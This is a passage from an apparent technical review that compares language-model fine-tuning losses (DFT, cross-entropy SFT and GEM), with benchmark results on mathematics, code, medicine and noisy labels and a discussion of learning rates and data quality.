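| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.68% before fine-tuning, 2.48% after SFT and 8.56% after DFT. These scores correspond to about 32, 12 and 41 correct answers in 480 attempts, so DFT's lead over the original model is only nine answers. The difference is much clearer on MATH-500, where the same three models scored 40.1%, 54.0% and 68.2%.

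DFT also did better than ordinary SFT in programming. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. The gains over SFT were small on problems with images.

### Subjects the model knows and subjects it doesn't

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, repeated the mathematics experiment with nearly the same settings and got nearly the same results, including 6.04%, 2.70% and 8.75% on AIME. They then asked whether the advantage held elsewhere, using 8 pretrained models and 27 benchmarks in 7 fields. They studied a family of losses,

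f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

which approaches cross-entropy as α approaches 0 and has the same gradient as DFT when α is 1. The pull on the correct token's score is p^α · (1 − p). It is greatest at p = α/(1 + α), so a larger α moves the emphasis to more probable tokens.

They estimated how well a model had already learned a subject by averaging the probabilities it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters.

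| Subject | Average probability before training | Before (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | α = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Questions in seven low-resource languages | – | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Letter puzzles | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The contrast on the puzzles was sharper for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 35.2% of them after training with cross-entropy and none with the DFT-type loss. In medicine, neither loss was reliably better across the four models tested.

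Model size had a similar effect to subject. In general conversation, a judge preferred the DFT-type model's answers in 42% of comparisons when both models had 3 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. But the learning rate also fell, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest models to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, so size may not be the only cause.

When a model is already accurate on a subject, an unlikely token in the training data is often an unusual choice of words or a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens left with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation. If the data wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, DFT would largely keep a model that already answered Canberra from learning the error.

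Li, Qiu and colleagues tested this protection on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. With clean labels, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% after training with cross-entropy and 86.2% with the DFT-type loss. When they added some wrong labels, the scores fell to 27.2% and 85.0%. They describe the amount of noise as small, so it is surprising that the cross-entropy score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The size of this effect needs to be replicated.

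A simpler method worked as well as DFT in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when trained with ordinary cross-entropy that skips every token with a probability below 0.2, compared with 36.5% for the DFT-type loss and 22.7% for ordinary SFT. The benefit therefore comes from giving unlikely tokens less weight and doesn't depend on the exact correction derived from the policy-gradient argument.

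### Why new facts suffer

Li, Qiu and colleagues also proved a theorem about which loss reduces a model's errors faster at the very start of training. The DFT-type loss is faster if, in at least 70% of cases, the model gives the true token and the token in the data a combined probability of at least 0.55. Cross-entropy is faster if the model gives every token the same probability. The proof uses an idealised network and doesn't cover later training.

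When the model gives the correct token a low probability, DFT makes a much smaller update than cross-entropy. For example, if all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, the gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of almost 1 under cross-entropy and about 0.00003 under DFT. Such a small update leaves the token's probability low, so the next DFT update is also small.

Suppose a model gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.001, and each training step raises that token's score by a tenth of the gradient's magnitude while the other scores stay fixed. Cross-entropy takes about 80 steps to bring the probability to 0.5, and DFT takes about 10,000. If the token starts at 0.3, cross-entropy takes about 14 steps and DFT about 36. DFT is thus only moderately slower at strengthening an answer the model partly knows, but it may never finish teaching the model a new one.

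Wu and colleagues found this weakness themselves. On Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts, and TALR's poor results on invented authors support this recommendation. Even if DFT avoided the false answers that come with learning new facts, the model still couldn't answer questions about facts it hadn't learned.

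According to Yu and colleagues, the underlying problem is that you can't tell a difficult but necessary step from noise by its low probability alone. Some newer methods also use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

### Sharper distributions

DFT also makes a model's choices more uniform. Suppose 90% of the training solutions continue a certain phrase with "so" and 10% with "thus". Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. DFT instead increases

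0.9 · p(so) + 0.1 · p(thus)

which is greatest when the model always writes "so". The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature.

*PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT pushed already probable tokens towards certainty and suppressed improbable ones more than ordinary SFT did, and that it moved the model further from its original predictions. DFT takes its weights from the model being trained, so a token that gains probability also gains weight. *PriFT* takes the weights from the frozen pretrained model instead. *SoFT* (2026) describes another variant, ASFT, which adds a KL penalty to DFT to limit the drift.

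Sharpening may explain part of DFT's success in mathematics. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, where one unlucky token can spoil a long solution, so ordinary SFT might achieve some of the same gain at a lower temperature. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 140,000 of its own correct solutions. It averaged 24.0% with cross-entropy and 35.4% with DFT, compared with 32.0% for RL with GRPO. The model's own solutions can't have contained much that was unfamiliar to it, so sharpening is a plausible reason for the gap.

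This also makes the subjects harder to compare. Li, Qiu and colleagues tested mathematics at a temperature of 1.0 but medicine and the letter puzzles at 0. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so a sharper distribution helps little. The difference in temperature can't explain the complete failure on the puzzles, but it may have widened DFT's lead in mathematics.

### GEM: keeping alternatives alive

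Sharpening is a disadvantage for a developer who wants varied answers, for instance to prepare a model for RL. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), which changes the loss to keep answers varied. It alters how training lowers the scores of tokens that are not in the data.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. Cross-entropy raises the third token's score with a strength of 0.8 and lowers the others with strengths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. This continues until the third token has all the probability. If the training text is "I like coffee", training also lowers the score of "tea", even though it is a good alternative.

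In its simplest form, GEM lowers only the score of the most probable wrong token, and stops once the correct token has become the most probable. The practical version replaces the model's probabilities f in the gradient with

q_j = f_j^(1/β) / Σ_k f_k^(1/β)

When β is 1, this is cross-entropy. Li, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.7. With that value, the strengths for the three wrong tokens in the example become about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06, so more of the push falls on the strongest competitor and less on the weakest. The push also fades sooner as the correct token's probability approaches 1.

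They proved that the best solution for a known data distribution P is proportional to P^β. In the example with "so" and "thus", this gives probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, slightly more even than in the data. The same solution minimises a KL divergence measured on the model's own samples, minus an entropy bonus.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions for three epochs.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
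|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's output | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Programming tasks solved, one attempt (%) | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Programming tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts (%) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Average loss on six general tests (points) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The single-attempt scores are practically equal, so the added variety didn't make individual answers worse. GEM also shouldn't have DFT's difficulty with new facts, because its formula still produces a large update toward a correct token when the model gives that token a low probability.

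### Could tuning or better data do the same?

A new loss can look better than it is if it is compared with the old one at a learning rate that suits only the new loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards On-Policy SFT* that each loss needs its own learning-rate search, since multiplying every token's loss by 2 is roughly equivalent to doubling the learning rate. That is true of plain gradient descent. Adam largely cancels a uniform factor, but weights that vary across tokens can still change the best learning rate.

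The available tests suggest that learning-rate tuning alone doesn't explain DFT's gains on NuminaMath. Wu and colleagues tried four learning rates from 1e-5 to 2e-4 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and DFT outperformed standard fine-tuning at all of them. Li, Qiu and colleagues tried rates as low as 1e-6, with one model per setting, and saw no notable change over most of the range.

But the advantage disappeared with other data. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained three models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from the DeepMath dataset. The table shows average accuracy on three competition-level tests.

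| Model | Before (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) | SFT on rewritten data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | 23.9 | 17.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.5 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.6 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 44.6 |

DFT made the first model much worse and tied with SFT on the other two. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which would reduce any benefit from sharpening. They share a co-author with the DFT paper and were testing a rival loss, so this isn't a fully independent replication. Their result also conflicts with that of Wu and colleagues, who found that DFT beat SFT by 9 points on a different set of R1's solutions. The two experiments differ in model, data and sampling, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

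For the last column, Zhang and colleagues kept each model's own correct solutions. Where a model had failed, they gave it the reference answer and had it write a new solution, blending its predictions with its usual ones to preserve its style. Training with plain cross-entropy on this data beat both methods on the original data for all three models. Replacing cross-entropy with their own loss then added 1.8 points for the first model and slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

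In the original experiments, better data alone also produced much of the improvement that DFT did. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 18.0% after SFT on NuminaMath and 29.2% after SFT on R1's solutions, not far below the 31.6% it reached with DFT on NuminaMath. DFT on R1's solutions reached 38.2%, so combining the two helped more than either alone. However, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) found that training data with high reward scores harmed small models' mathematics under both SFT and DFT, which suggests that the data was the main cause.

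Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the best difficulty of training problems for ordinary SFT rises with the size of the training set. On synthetic arithmetic problems with a controlled number of steps, training on too few very hard problems lowered accuracy at every level of test difficulty. A developer with few examples may therefore get better results by choosing easier ones, without changing the loss.
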